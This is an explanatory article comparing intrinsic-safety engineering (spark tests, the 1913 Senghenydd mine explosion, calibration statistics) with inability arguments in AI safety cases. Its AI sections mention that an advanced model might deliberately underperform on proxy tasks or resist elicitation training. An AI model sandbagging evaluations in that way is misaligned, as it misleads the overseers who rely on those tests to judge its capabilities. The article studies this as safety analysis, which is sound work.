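# Intrinsic safety in explosive atmospheres as a precedent for arguments that an AI model cannot cause a harm

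## Energy limits, failure rates and claims that a system cannot cause harm

Intrinsic safety is a type of explosion protection for electrical equipment. It keeps the electrical and thermal energy in a circuit too low for a spark or hot component to ignite a given explosive atmosphere, even after specified parts of the circuit have failed. Manufacturers use it mainly for low-power devices, such as sensors, measuring instruments and two-way radios, that work in hazardous areas, where flammable gas, vapour or dust may be present in explosive concentrations. Refineries, chemical plants, coal mines and grain elevators all contain hazardous areas.

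Engineers classify a hazardous area by how often an explosive mixture is present. The international system has three zones for gases. As a rule of thumb, Zone 0 has an explosive atmosphere for more than 1,000 hours a year (such as the space above the liquid in a storage tank), Zone 1 for 10 to 1,000 hours, and Zone 2 for fewer than 10.

### Ignition, and two ways to deal with it

An explosion needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and the fuel and air must mix in the right proportions. Within that range, a spark ignites the mixture if it heats a small pocket of gas enough for a flame to spread outward faster than it loses heat. A weaker spark warms the gas, but no flame spreads. The minimum ignition energy is the smallest spark energy that ignites the most easily ignited mixture of a fuel with air under stated test conditions. Laboratories express it as the energy stored in a capacitor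 that they discharge through the gas, and for common fuel gases it is a fraction of a millijoule. A capacitor of C farads at V volts holds ½CV² joules, so one microfarad at 24 volts holds about 0.29 millijoules. A coil of L henries carrying I amps stores ½LI² joules and releases them when the circuit breaks.

A hot surface can ignite gas without a spark. Each fuel has an autoignition temperature, the lowest at which it catches fire with no other source of ignition, and a short circuit inside a semiconductor can make a component that hot. Equipment therefore has a temperature class as well as a gas group. The temperature class limits its surface temperature to 135 °C for T4 and 85 °C for T6. The gas group shows which gases it may be used in: IIA (such as propane), IIB (such as ethylene) or IIC (hydrogen and acetylene, which need the least energy to ignite). A device certified only for IIA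 may be used in propane but not in hydrogen, while one certified for IIC may be used in both.

The simplest protection is to keep electrical equipment out of the area. Where that is impossible, a manufacturer can put the equipment in a flameproof enclosure, a housing strong enough to withstand an explosion inside it. If gas seeps in and a spark ignites it, the hot products escape through long, narrow joints, such as the thread of a screwed cover, and cool too much on the way to ignite the gas outside. Flameproof protection suits motors, lighting and switchgear, which need too much power for an energy limit to be practical. The protection depends on the enclosure staying intact, because a damaged joint can let the flame out.

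An intrinsically safe circuit needs no such box because its sparks are too weak to ignite the gas. The designer limits the current with resistors and the voltage with Zener diodes, which conduct above a set voltage, and leaves out large capacitors and coils. The limiting parts often sit in a safety barrier outside the hazardous area, between the control panel and the cable that runs into the plant. Assessors then check that the circuit stays below the ignition limit, with a safety factor, even after a set number of countable faults (failures in parts that meet the standard's construction rules).

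The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023) is the governing standard for intrinsic safety. It applies to equipment whose circuits "themselves are incapable of causing ignition" of the surrounding atmosphere. That claim holds only under stated conditions, including air pressure between 60 and 110 kilopascals. The standard also covers equipment that is intrinsically safe only in some states, for example on battery power with the mains supply removed.

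Safety engineers outside the explosives field make a similar distinction. The European machinery standard *EN ISO 12100* sets out three steps, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) illustrates. Designers first avoid the hazard or limit it at source, for example by using a less powerful engine so that a collision does less damage. Then they add protective devices, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down. Finally, they warn the user about the remaining risk. An energy limit on a circuit acts at source, whereas a flameproof enclosure puts protection around an ignition source that is still there.

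### What it costs to prove a low failure rate

A manufacturer could try to show from experience that its device hardly ever ignites gas. Suppose the device does so with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no ignition at all is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would still turn up one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. To show a failure rate below one in a million per device-year, the manufacturer needs about three million device-years without a failure, such as 300,000 devices running for ten years. If one device ignites gas in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million device-years.

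Even that understates the difficulty, because the formula assumes independent trials, and devices from one factory can share a defect. It also assumes that future use will resemble past use. A device in Zone 2 is exposed to explosive gas for fewer than 10 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a clean record there may be due more to the absence of gas than to the design. In Zone 0, the same device would be exposed for at least a hundred times as long. A change to the circuit also casts doubt on whether the old record still applies, and this method can reveal a bad design only through an explosion.

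With an energy limit, the number of sparks does not matter as long as the strongest spark the circuit can produce, even with faults, has less energy than the gas needs to ignite. The assessor has to establish these two energies and the list of faults, and can do that before anyone sells a device.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers of AI models have even less experience to count. One way they can justify releasing a model is with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case includes objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.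 The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the system has an annual probability of 10⁻⁷ or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million system-years without such an event to support that objective from experience alone. The threshold is only an example, but no objective of that order can be demonstrated statistically, so the developer needs another kind of argument.

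Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), or in jail (control), or somebody who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference, which for AI means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser). An inability argument claims that the AI system is not capable of causing an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Its standard structure has six parts:

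1. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm if the model were unrestricted.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them presumably cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, here on demonstrations of the tasks themselves.
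4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has for the tasks.
5. The model remains unable to do them for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is competent enough, compared with the users and with the model, at finding harmful strategies.

Evaluations use proxy tasks because direct tests, such as having a model help to build a biological weapon, would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give the example of correctly answering more than 50% of a set of questions related to such weapons. Passing clearly shows some ability, but failing is harder to interpret because the model may do better with a different prompt, and a more advanced model might deliberately underperform.

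Fine-tuning is meant to close that gap. It is a form of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues regard training on human demonstrations as the best available method, but they list several ways it can miss an ability. The model might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations do not show, the training might go wrong, or there might be too few examples. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. They say that the assumptions behind the method are not well understood, so the fourth part of the structure depends on unfinished research.

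The red team's competence is at least as hard to establish. Much of what a model can do depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts ("scaffolding" in their paper), and they expect a red team to miss the best harness for a given task. They propose a margin of safety. Evaluators test the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and show that it fails even on versions much easier than the real one, so a better harness is unlikely to make it capable of the real task. Buhl and colleagues include a similar buffer in their example to allow for a year of expected gains from harnesses and prompting and for some further training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

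### Out of reach rather than rare

An inability argument is a claim that an AI system is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome, just as intrinsic safety is a claim that a circuit is incapable of causing ignition. Both are stronger claims than a low failure rate, which means only that the harm is rare. Both must also hold under adverse conditions, so circuit assessors assume that parts have failed, and model assessors assume that safeguards are gone and that somebody is trying to do harm. A control argument is the counterpart of a flameproof enclosure, since it starts from the premise that the model could cause harm and relies on monitoring or isolation to stop it.

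This comparison is this reference's own analysis, and nobody appears to have published it before. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) comes close. It starts from inherently safe design, which means excluding a hazard from a system, for example by filling an airship with something other than hydrogen. For machine learning, however, Varshney proposes using models that people can interpret and removing input features with no causal bearing on the outcome, rather than making a model too weak to do harm. A forum post, *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, comes closer. It calls for AIs "so limited that they are inherently safe", on the model of reactors in which enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion can never gather. One reply objects that such an AI would be proportionately less useful.

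That objection applies to both fields. Intrinsic safety is no use for a large motor, because a motor that drew so little power could not do its job. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong in the confidence they can give but weak in their application to very powerful systems, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. A plant engineer who needs a large motor can use a flameproof enclosure, which has an established standard, but Buhl and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of AI systems with far more dangerous capabilities.

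The comparison is weaker here because the two claims have different origins. A designer chooses a circuit's resistors to keep it below the ignition limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers discover an AI model's abilities after training. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticize AI safety cases in general on this basis. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show it is safe. They want AI developers to show comparable decisions, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

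An inability argument can in principle start from a model's design. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. This is close to an energy limit, because no prompt can supply the missing part. Inability is much harder to claim for weapons or hacking, where the model already handles the text and code that the task requires, so developers argue it mostly from tests.

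A claim that a system cannot cause harm still involves probability. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the probability of safety that a claim states from confidence that the argument for it is sound. A developer who claims that a system poses no cyber risk sets that probability to one, so any remaining doubt is about whether the argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues applied this distinction to a small fragment of a published inability case for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), in which all seven components had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needed about 99.3%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could reach such figures for judgements about uncertain future events, but add that several independent arguments for the same claim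 might give more confidence than a single chain.

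## Mine signalling bells, 1913 to 1916: a voltage limit that did not prevent ignition

In 1914, the owners of a Welsh coal mine defended their signalling bells with an argument that resembles the one for intrinsic safety. The bells sparked whenever they rang, but the owners said the sparks were too weak to ignite gas. The law allowed signalling batteries of up to 25 volts, and the mine's bells ran on much less. Over the next two years, experimenters found that some mining bells could ignite gas at 3 or 4 volts.

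### The explosion at Senghenydd

On 14 October 1913, an explosion at the Universal Colliery in Senghenydd killed 439 men and boys. A fall of stone killed another man while he fought the fires underground, according to The Colliery Guardian's *Reports on the Senghenydd Explosion* (1914). The Northern Mine Research Society's *Universal. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire. 14th. October, 1913* ranks the explosion as the worst in British mining history. It probably began with firedamp, the flammable gas (mostly methane) that seeps out of coal. The first blast would have raised coal dust from the roadways, and the dust then exploded.

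The mine had more than a dozen sets of electric signalling apparatus, which The Colliery Guardian (1914) described in its account of the official inquiry. Each set had a battery of six to nine dry cells, an electric bell, and two bare steel wires that ran 12 to 18 inches apart along the side of the roadway. A miner signalled by pinching the wires together or bridging them with a knife or file.

The bells were tremblers, in which an electromagnet pulls the hammer towards the gong, and this movement opens a contact that cuts off the magnet's current. A spring then returns the hammer, the contact closes, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The circuit therefore sparked inside the bell each time the contact opened, and at the wires when the miner broke the connection. The bell had a cast-iron cover, but gas could get through it.

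Richard Redmayne, the Chief Inspector of Mines, led the inquiry. He thought it very probable that falls of roof had released gas on a sloping road called the Mafeking incline. The Colliery Guardian (1914) reported his finding that the only apparent means of ignition there were sparks from the signalling apparatus and from falling rock. Evan Williams, the chairman of the South Wales coal owners' association, sat with him as an assessor and disagreed. He blamed an open light at the station where miners had their lamps relit. The Dominion (1914), a New Zealand newspaper, had carried a similar finding in January, which pointed to a naked light at the lamp station and left open whether an electric spark was responsible. A century later, CEP Magazine gave the cause as sparks from equipment, "possibly an electric bell signal". The bell remains a possible cause, but nobody at the inquiry proved it.

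The managers had been warned about bells. Redmayne considered it proven beyond reasonable doubt that sparks from an electric bell had caused an explosion at Bedwas Colliery in March 1912. According to the Northern Mine Research Society, Dr. Atkinson of the mines inspectorate sent a letter about it to owners throughout South Wales that August.

### The evidence at 9 volts

The regulations called for precautions against "open sparking" in mines with flammable gas. Counsel for the owners argued that the signalling sparks were not intense enough to ignite gas, so in effect there was no open sparking. This was an inability argument, and the inquiry had to decide whether the evidence supported it.

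Robert Nelson, the government's electrical inspector of mines, ran tests at the New Tredegar rescue station in January 1914. He connected a bell from Senghenydd to nine dry cells, which gave about 13.5 volts, and rubbed a knife edge along two wires in an explosive mixture. The gas ignited at this voltage but not at lower ones.

In February, The Colliery Guardian (1914) reported Nelson's evidence to the inquiry. He was satisfied that the suspected battery had never exceeded 9 volts, although another witness, who measured it differently, had found more than 10. Nelson accepted that the apparatus complied strictly with the old regulations, but he called the margin between 9 and 13.5 volts "altogether inadequate" because a fault in the bell could increase the current. He was also sure that longer tests would produce ignitions at lower voltages.

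His results support that caution. Even at 13.5 volts, the gas ignited only twice in 20 minutes. Since a dangerous circuit can take ten minutes on average to ignite the gas, a short run at 9 volts without an ignition is weak evidence that 9 volts is safe.

Another expert said he would stake his reputation on advising the Senghenydd men that conditions there were electrically safe, but he would not vouch for any other bell at 9 volts until he had tested it. W. M. Thornton, professor of electrical engineering at Armstrong College in Newcastle, told the inquiry that quite large sparks could fail to ignite the most flammable mixture, and that "the eye was no guide". Even so, Thornton regarded 10 volts as dangerous in a gassy mine.

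Miners had misjudged sparks before. In the eighteenth century, some worked by the light of a steel mill, a hand-cranked device that spun a steel disc against a flint. Explosions at Wallsend, on the River Tyne, in 1784 and 1785 showed that its sparks could ignite firedamp. People had known that a candle would ignite the gas but thought the sparks were too weak. They based that belief on experience of sparks that had not yet ignited anything, without measuring what it took to ignite firedamp.

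### Energy in the coil

The New Tredegar tests used the battery's voltage as the measure of danger. Williams objected to this, even though he thought the bells were not to blame. According to The Colliery Guardian (1914), he wrote that voltage was only one factor, "and not the most important one", and that 9 volts in one installation could be more dangerous than 12 volts in another.

The reason lies in the energy stored in the bell's coil, ½LI², where the inductance L measures how strongly the coil resists a change in current. The energy sits in a magnetic field, which collapses when the circuit breaks and drives current across the gap as a spark. If a battery of V volts drives a steady current through a total resistance R, the current is V/R, and the stored energy is:

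½L(V/R)²

Two circuits with the same battery can therefore produce very different sparks. Doubling the inductance doubles the stored energy, and halving the resistance quadruples it. The voltage across the gap can also exceed the battery's voltage, because the collapsing field adds a voltage equal to the inductance times the rate at which the current falls. Thornton (1915), in *A New Battery Signalling Bell*, found that the peak voltage was about ten times the battery voltage in good bells.

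R. V. Wheeler, chief chemist to the government's Explosions in Mines Committee, tested the effect for the inquiry. He compared a Senghenydd bell with one that Thornton had lent him, "bell A", in air containing about 8% methane. Both had a resistance of 10 ohms, but the Senghenydd bell had an inductance of 0.344 henries and bell A only 0.135. In the results that The Colliery Guardian (1914) printed, the Senghenydd bell needed three dry cells to ignite the gas, which gave 4.5 volts and 0.45 amps. Bell A needed five, which gave 7.5 volts and 0.70 amps. The stored energies were:

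Senghenydd bell: ½ × 0.344 × 0.45² ≈ 0.035 joules

Bell A: ½ × 0.135 × 0.70² ≈ 0.033 joules

The voltages differ by two-thirds, but the energies are almost equal. Both are far above the fraction of a millijoule that ignites methane in a laboratory capacitor test, probably because the iron core and metal contacts absorbed much of the heat.

Wheeler also added resistance to the Senghenydd circuit to imitate long signalling wires, at about 13 ohms per mile. The gas ignited at 4.5 volts with the bell alone and at 22.5 volts with another 50 ohms in the circuit. Across five such tests, the voltage needed rose fivefold, but the current stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 amps. A miner who broke the circuit near the battery could thus produce a dangerous spark, even if breaking it at the far end of the line would be harmless.

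These results undermined the evidence from New Tredegar. Wheeler had ignited methane with a Senghenydd bell at half the 9 volts that had seemed harmless at New Tredegar. The way he broke the circuit may explain part of the difference. At the lowest voltages, his team needed 30 or 40 tries to get an ignition when they moved the contacts by hand, but a motor-driven device ignited the gas on the first or second break. In Nelson's tests, somebody had rubbed a knife along the wires by hand.

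Thornton (1914), in *The Limiting Conditions for the Safe Use of Electricity in Coal Mining*, described Wheeler's tests differently. He wrote that the 4.5-volt spark occurred at the contact inside the bell, and he reported no ignition at the signal wires up to 26 volts. His later work with Wheeler showed that sparks at the wires could ignite gas too.

This evidence does not prove that the bells caused the explosion at Senghenydd. Williams pointed out that old cells lose much of their voltage when they supply current, and he put the working voltage in the mine below 6 volts. Six volts across a 10-ohm bell would drive 0.6 amps, more than Wheeler needed for ignition. With a mile of wire in the circuit, the current would drop to about 0.26 amps, and Wheeler saw little risk below 0.30. Whether a spark could have ignited the gas therefore depends on where along the wires it occurred. Williams also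 argued, from the position of the coal trams, that nobody had been signalling when the explosion happened.

### The 1916 report

Wheeler and Thornton published a fuller study through the Home Office in July 1916, which appears in The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916). They tested bells from several makers and found that some types in legal use were unsafe even at 3 or 4 volts. Other types, also legal, had devices to suppress the spark and were safe at the legal maximum of 25 volts.

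For many bells, the current that would ignite gas was only slightly higher than the current needed to ring them. For some it was lower, so the bell could not ring without a dangerous spark. Relays, which use a weak current in the signal wires to switch on a separate bell circuit, were no better. The most common relays became dangerous with more than four wet cells, and most mines used at least six.

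Wheeler and Thornton doubted that lowering the voltage limit would be wise. A maximum of 15 volts would not improve safety, because the worst bells would still ignite gas, and it would make most bells harder to ring.

Wheeler and Thornton proposed changes to the circuit instead. Wet Leclanché cells, which most mines already used, have a high internal resistance that limits the current. A maker could also wind the bell's coil with brass wire, which has about six times the resistance of copper. With one such bell, 25 volts from wet cells could not drive enough current to ignite the most sensitive mixture of methane and air. Another method was to add a second winding with its ends joined. When the main current stops, the collapsing field drives a current around this second winding, which slows the collapse and so reduces the voltage at the gap. With a bell of this type, they obtained an ignition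 only after raising the supply to 41 volts.

Their measurements also showed that stored energy alone did not fully predict ignition. They varied the number of turns on a bell's magnet and recorded the lowest current that ignited gas when a machine broke the circuit rapidly. The table gives three of the ten results in The Colliery Guardian (1916), with the stored energy calculated from them.

| Inductance L (henries) | Igniting current I (amps) | L × I | Stored energy ½LI² (millijoules) |
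|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 91 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 8 |

The energy needed for ignition fell by a factor of eleven, while L × I hardly changed. Wheeler and Thornton attributed this to how quickly the circuit was broken. In a rapid break, the spark's ability to ignite gas depends on the voltage that the collapsing field induces, which in these tests was proportional to L × I. It depends on the energy, ½LI², in a slow break, and follows an intermediate rule at speeds in between. Wheeler's earlier contacts had been mounted on a slowly turning table, which may be why his two bells ignited gas at nearly equal energies.

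If a regulator had taken the 33 millijoules of bell A as the ignition limit and approved any coil that stored less, the coils in the last two rows of the table would have passed, though both ignited gas. Energy was a better measure than voltage, but an energy limit was valid only for the kind of break used in the test.

Whether a spark ignited gas could depend as much on the contacts as on the circuit. Watts (1914), in *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries*, tried to make the signal wires safe by connecting a condenser (a capacitor) across them to absorb the energy of the spark. He tested it in coke-oven gas, which ignites more easily than methane, because he reasoned that a system safe in that gas would also be safe in a mine. Modern spark tests can include a safety margin in the same way. Two cells caused an explosion without the condenser, but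 with it he repeatedly rubbed two galvanized wires together and got no ignition, even with ten cells.

Watts then soldered a piece of file to one wire, because miners often signalled with a file. Three cells were enough to cause an explosion. He increased the capacitance tenfold, and the gas still exploded at three or four cells. When he went back to plain wires, ten cells were safe again. He could not explain the result, but he concluded that the condenser was useless as protection. The harsher gas had given him a margin against one kind of error, but not against using a test contact that differed from the tool miners used.

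The 25-volt rule did not guarantee safety because it limited the wrong quantity. An inspector could easily check a battery's voltage, but ignition depended on the current, the coil and how the circuit broke. Compliance was therefore poor evidence that a bell could not ignite gas, and a lower voltage limit would have had the same flaw. Proxy tasks for AI models carry a similar risk if they measure something other than the ability that would cause harm.

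Williams had already argued in 1914 that investigators must consider every characteristic of a signalling installation. Intrinsic safety turned that approach into a design method. Hutcheon's *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)* (1982) traces the technique to mine signalling after the 1913 disaster. The first certificate for equipment used above ground came in 1936, and the first formal standard in 1945.

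## The spark test: how inability to ignite gas is measured

Wheeler and Thornton found in 1916 that the current needed to ignite gas depends on how fast the circuit breaks, and Watts had found that the metal of the contacts matters too. Two people could therefore test the same circuit and disagree about whether it was safe. Laboratories now use a standard machine, the spark test apparatus, which repeatedly makes and breaks a circuit inside an explosive test gas. A circuit passes if the gas does not ignite.

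A run without an ignition does not always mean that the circuit is safe. The test apparatus may be in poor condition, so laboratories check it with a calibration circuit. A dangerous circuit may also pass by luck, and laboratories guard against this with a safety factor.

### The apparatus and the gas

The 2006 edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard describes a chamber of at least 250 cubic centimetres that contains two electrodes. One is a cadmium disc with two slots, and the other is a holder with four tungsten wires, each 0.2 mm thick. The wires are 11 mm long but the holder is 10 mm from the disc, so they bend and drag across the cadmium. A motor turns the holder 80 times a minute, while gears turn the disc more slowly in the opposite direction. Each wire closes the circuit when it touches the disc and breaks it when it slides off.

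The chamber holds the mixture of fuel and air that ignites most easily, which is found by experiment. The test uses 8.3% methane or 5.25% propane, whereas fuel and oxygen would balance exactly at about 9.5% methane or 4.0% propane. Litchfield (1980), in *Practical Ignition Problems Related to Intrinsic Safety in Mine Equipment*, put the most easily ignited propane mixture in this type of apparatus at about 5.2%.

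Sparks in a mine seldom come from tungsten or cadmium, so Peterson (2002) studied more realistic metals, such as copper, brass and steel, in *Influence of Electrode Material on Spark Ignition Probability*. In the *Spark Ignition Test* (2016) of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the current setting depends on the metal. With a coil in the circuit, MSHA expects methane to ignite at 106 milliamps on a cadmium disc but sets 160 milliamps for a copper one, at which the coil stores about 2.3 times as much energy. For accident investigations, MSHA uses a brass disc and leaves out the safety factor, presumably because investigators want to know what the equipment could have done in the mine.

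### A test from start to finish

MSHA's procedure, ASTP2232, has the following main steps:

1. An engineer works out which normal or fault condition would produce the most dangerous spark and builds a test circuit to reproduce it. Among the manufacturer's sample components, the engineer picks the one that would store the most energy.
2. The engineer raises the energy at the spark to 1.5 times its normal value, for example by raising the supply voltage by the square root of 1.5, or about 22%.
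3. The test gas flows through the chamber for at least a minute.
4. The engineer connects the calibration circuit, which must ignite the gas within 400 turns of the wire holder. After that, nobody may open the chamber or adjust the wires, disc or gas flow until the test is over.
5. The engineer connects the test circuit and runs it for 1,000 turns, reversing the polarity halfway through.
6. If the gas ignites, the circuit fails. If it does not, the engineer starts a second calibration within 15 minutes.

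The 2006 IEC text requires 400 turns of the test apparatus for a direct-current circuit, 200 at each polarity, which takes five minutes. An alternating-current circuit requires 1,000 turns. The tester repeats the run at each point where a wire might break, short-circuit or touch earth, and the circuit fails if there is a single ignition at any point.

The current edition dates from 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidelines for implementation of Revised IS/IEC 60079 (Part 11)* (2025) lists 173 changes from the previous edition. None alters the number of turns, though the list is not exhaustive. The new edition adds a minimum ignition current for calibration and lets a laboratory check the apparatus after an unexpected failure. Both changes are probably meant to catch an apparatus so sensitive that safe circuits fail the test.

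IEC and MSHA both use a safety factor of 1.5 but apply it to different quantities. For a circuit with a coil, IEC multiplies the current by 1.5, which multiplies the stored energy by 2.25. MSHA multiplies the energy by 1.5, which multiplies the current by only about 1.22.

IEC also accepts a more easily ignited gas instead of extra current. For mining equipment, a tester can replace the methane mixture with 52% hydrogen in air, which should ignite at about two-thirds of the current. MSHA forbids this substitution. IEC prefers higher voltage or current in the standard gas, according to a corrigendum to the new edition (IEC, 2023).

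The extra energy has to reach the spark, and MSHA gives an example in which it does not. A solenoid has 13-volt Zener diodes across its coil, and a tester raises the supply to 16 volts to apply the safety factor. The diodes still hold the coil at 13 volts, so the spark is no stronger. The tester must replace them with 16-volt diodes for the test and confirm the result by measuring at the terminals of the spark test apparatus.

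### Calibration as a positive control

In laboratory science, a positive control is a sample known to give a positive result, used to show that the test can detect one. The calibration circuit serves as the positive control for the spark test. Without it, if the gas did not ignite, the cause might be worn wires or the wrong gas mixture, so the result would be as hard to interpret as a model's failure on a proxy task.

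IEC's calibration circuit has a 24-volt supply and a 95-millihenry coil with no iron core. It must ignite the gas within 440 turns, at a current that depends on the gas. The coil's stored energy, ½LI², follows from that current:

Methane: ½ × 0.095 × 0.110² ≈ 575 microjoules

Hydrogen: ½ × 0.095 × 0.030² ≈ 43 microjoules

The table gives the settings for all four gas groups, with the energy calculated at the lowest permitted current. Group I is mining equipment.

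| Gas group | Test gas in air | Calibration current (milliamps) | Stored energy (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.3% methane | 110–111 | 575 |
| IIA | 5.25% propane | 100–101 | 475 |
| IIB | 7.8% ethylene | 65–66 | 201 |
| IIC | 21% hydrogen | 30–30.5 | 43 |

If the calibration circuit fails to ignite the gas, the tester checks the circuit and the mixture, then cleans or replaces the wires and, if necessary, conditions or replaces the disc.

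The second calibration matters because the wires wear and collect deposits during a test. If that calibration fails, a test with no ignition is void. But MSHA counts an ignition as a failure of the circuit whether or not the calibration succeeds, because it shows that the circuit can ignite the gas.

Calibration checks the apparatus but does not predict which circuits will pass. MSHA's procedure includes a specimen data sheet for a relay with a 125.7-millihenry coil carrying 151.4 milliamps. That coil stored about 1.4 millijoules, roughly 2.5 times as much as the calibration coil. The calibration circuit ignited the gas before and after the test, but the relay circuit did not ignite it in 1,000 turns of the apparatus. The relay's supply voltage was lower, and its iron core probably absorbed some of the energy.

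Calibration also cannot show that the test circuit was working properly. A capacitor needs time to recharge between sparks, so testers may have to remove some of the wires or slow the machine. MSHA then increases the number of turns to keep the number of sparks the same.

### What 400 turns can prove

With four wires, 400 turns make about 1,600 contacts. If none of them ignites the gas, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on the probability of ignition per contact:

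3/1,600 ≈ 0.19%

The 0.19% bound assumes that contacts are independent, which is doubtful because the same four wires wear throughout the run. Even if they are independent, the bound is weak. A switch with that ignition rate, sparking once a minute in explosive gas, would cause an explosion after about nine hours on average. MSHA's 1,000 turns make about 4,000 contacts and lower the bound only to 0.075%.

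Running the test for longer would add assurance slowly. The apparatus makes about 320 contacts a minute, so a laboratory would need about 65 days without an ignition to show that a single circuit ignites the gas in fewer than one in ten million contacts. The extra assurance has to come from the safety factor and from knowing how quickly ignition becomes less likely as the current falls.

In *Probability of Spark Ignition in Intrinsically Safe Circuits* (1988), James Cawley of the US Bureau of Mines measured how often sparks from circuits with resistors, coils and capacitors ignited 8.3% methane. For low currents, he planned enough sparks to expect about five ignitions, so that the chance of seeing none by luck was less than 1%. Some runs lasted five million sparks, which takes nearly 11 days at the standard speed.

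The table gives his results for a 100-millihenry coil at 24 volts, which is close to the calibration circuit. The second and fourth columns are calculated from his figures.

| Current (milliamps) | Stored energy (microjoules) | Ignitions per million sparks | Chance of no ignition in 1,600 sparks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 744 | 1,200 | 15% |
| 116 | 673 | 780 | 29% |
| 110 | 605 | 310 | 61% |
| 105 | 551 | 130 | 81% |
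| 90 | 405 | none in 5 million | over 99.9% |

At 110 milliamps, the circuit could ignite methane but had a 61% chance of producing 1,600 sparks without doing so. Without a safety factor, a circuit as dangerous as the calibration circuit would therefore pass a 400-turn test more often than not.

The same figures explain why engineers often had great difficulty getting the calibration circuit to ignite methane, as Cawley reported. The US standard of the time had lowered the calibration current to 100 milliamps, and he calculated that 400 turns at that current had a 92% chance of producing no ignition. He wanted the standard to return to 110 milliamps. In real runs, the gas ignites somewhat more often than calculated, because the wires also spark at the slots and as they slide.

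### How the safety factor helps

On a graph with logarithmic scales, Cawley's ignition rates fall close to a straight line. The probability of ignition P is therefore roughly proportional to a power of the current:

P ∝ I^m

The exponent m follows from any two points on the line. For the 100-millihenry coil, the results at 122 and 105 milliamps give:

m = ln(1,200/130) / ln(122/105) ≈ 15

Multiplying the current by 1.5 thus multiplies the chance of ignition per spark by 1.5^15, or about 440. Suppose a manufacturer submits a circuit that carries 110 milliamps in use. With the IEC's safety factor, the laboratory tests it at 165 milliamps. If the line continues that far, the chance of ignition per spark rises from 0.031% to about 14%, and the gas will almost certainly ignite within the first few dozen turns. The circuit's chance of passing falls from 61% to almost zero.

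The calculation also works in reverse, from a passed test to a bound on the ignition rate at normal current. If a similar circuit passes at 1.5 times its normal current, its ignition rate at that higher current is probably below 0.19%. The rate at normal current is 440 times lower, so it is probably below about four in a million. MSHA's test raises the current less, so the rate at normal current is only about 21 times lower than at the test current. This gives a weaker bound of about 36 in a million, even though MSHA's test makes 2.5 times as many contacts.

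These bounds depend on the slope of the line, which Cawley found varied between circuits. The same test result therefore supports a stronger conclusion for one circuit than for another. For resistor circuits at 40 volts, the ignition rate fell from 410 per million sparks at 430 milliamps to 1.7 per million at 205 milliamps. That gives an exponent of about 7, so dividing the current by 1.5 lowers the rate only about twentyfold.

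Cawley also found evidence that ignition stops altogether below some current. He estimated that the 100-millihenry line, if extended to 90 milliamps, would give four ignitions per million sparks, or about 20 in five million. He ran five million sparks at that current and saw no ignitions. That is very unlikely to be chance, provided the apparatus kept its sensitivity throughout the run. Under the IEC's factor, a circuit that just passed at 110 milliamps would carry about 73 milliamps in normal use, well below the 90 at which he saw no ignitions.

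A threshold would fit the physics of ignition, and Cawley suggested that a circuit below it might have "an infinite safety factor". His evidence was much weaker for some circuits. For resistive circuits at 30 volts, his line predicted fewer than one ignition in the five million sparks of the lowest test, so seeing none was weak evidence of a threshold. He put his statistical confidence in that point at 41%.

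### Reference curves

Many simple circuits are never tested in the spark apparatus. Under the IEC standard, an assessor can instead compare a circuit's voltage, current, inductance and capacitance with published curves and tables, which are based on large numbers of spark tests. At 26 volts in hydrogen, for example, the table permits a capacitance of up to 0.35 microfarads without a safety factor, but only 0.099 microfarads with a safety factor of 1.5 on voltage.

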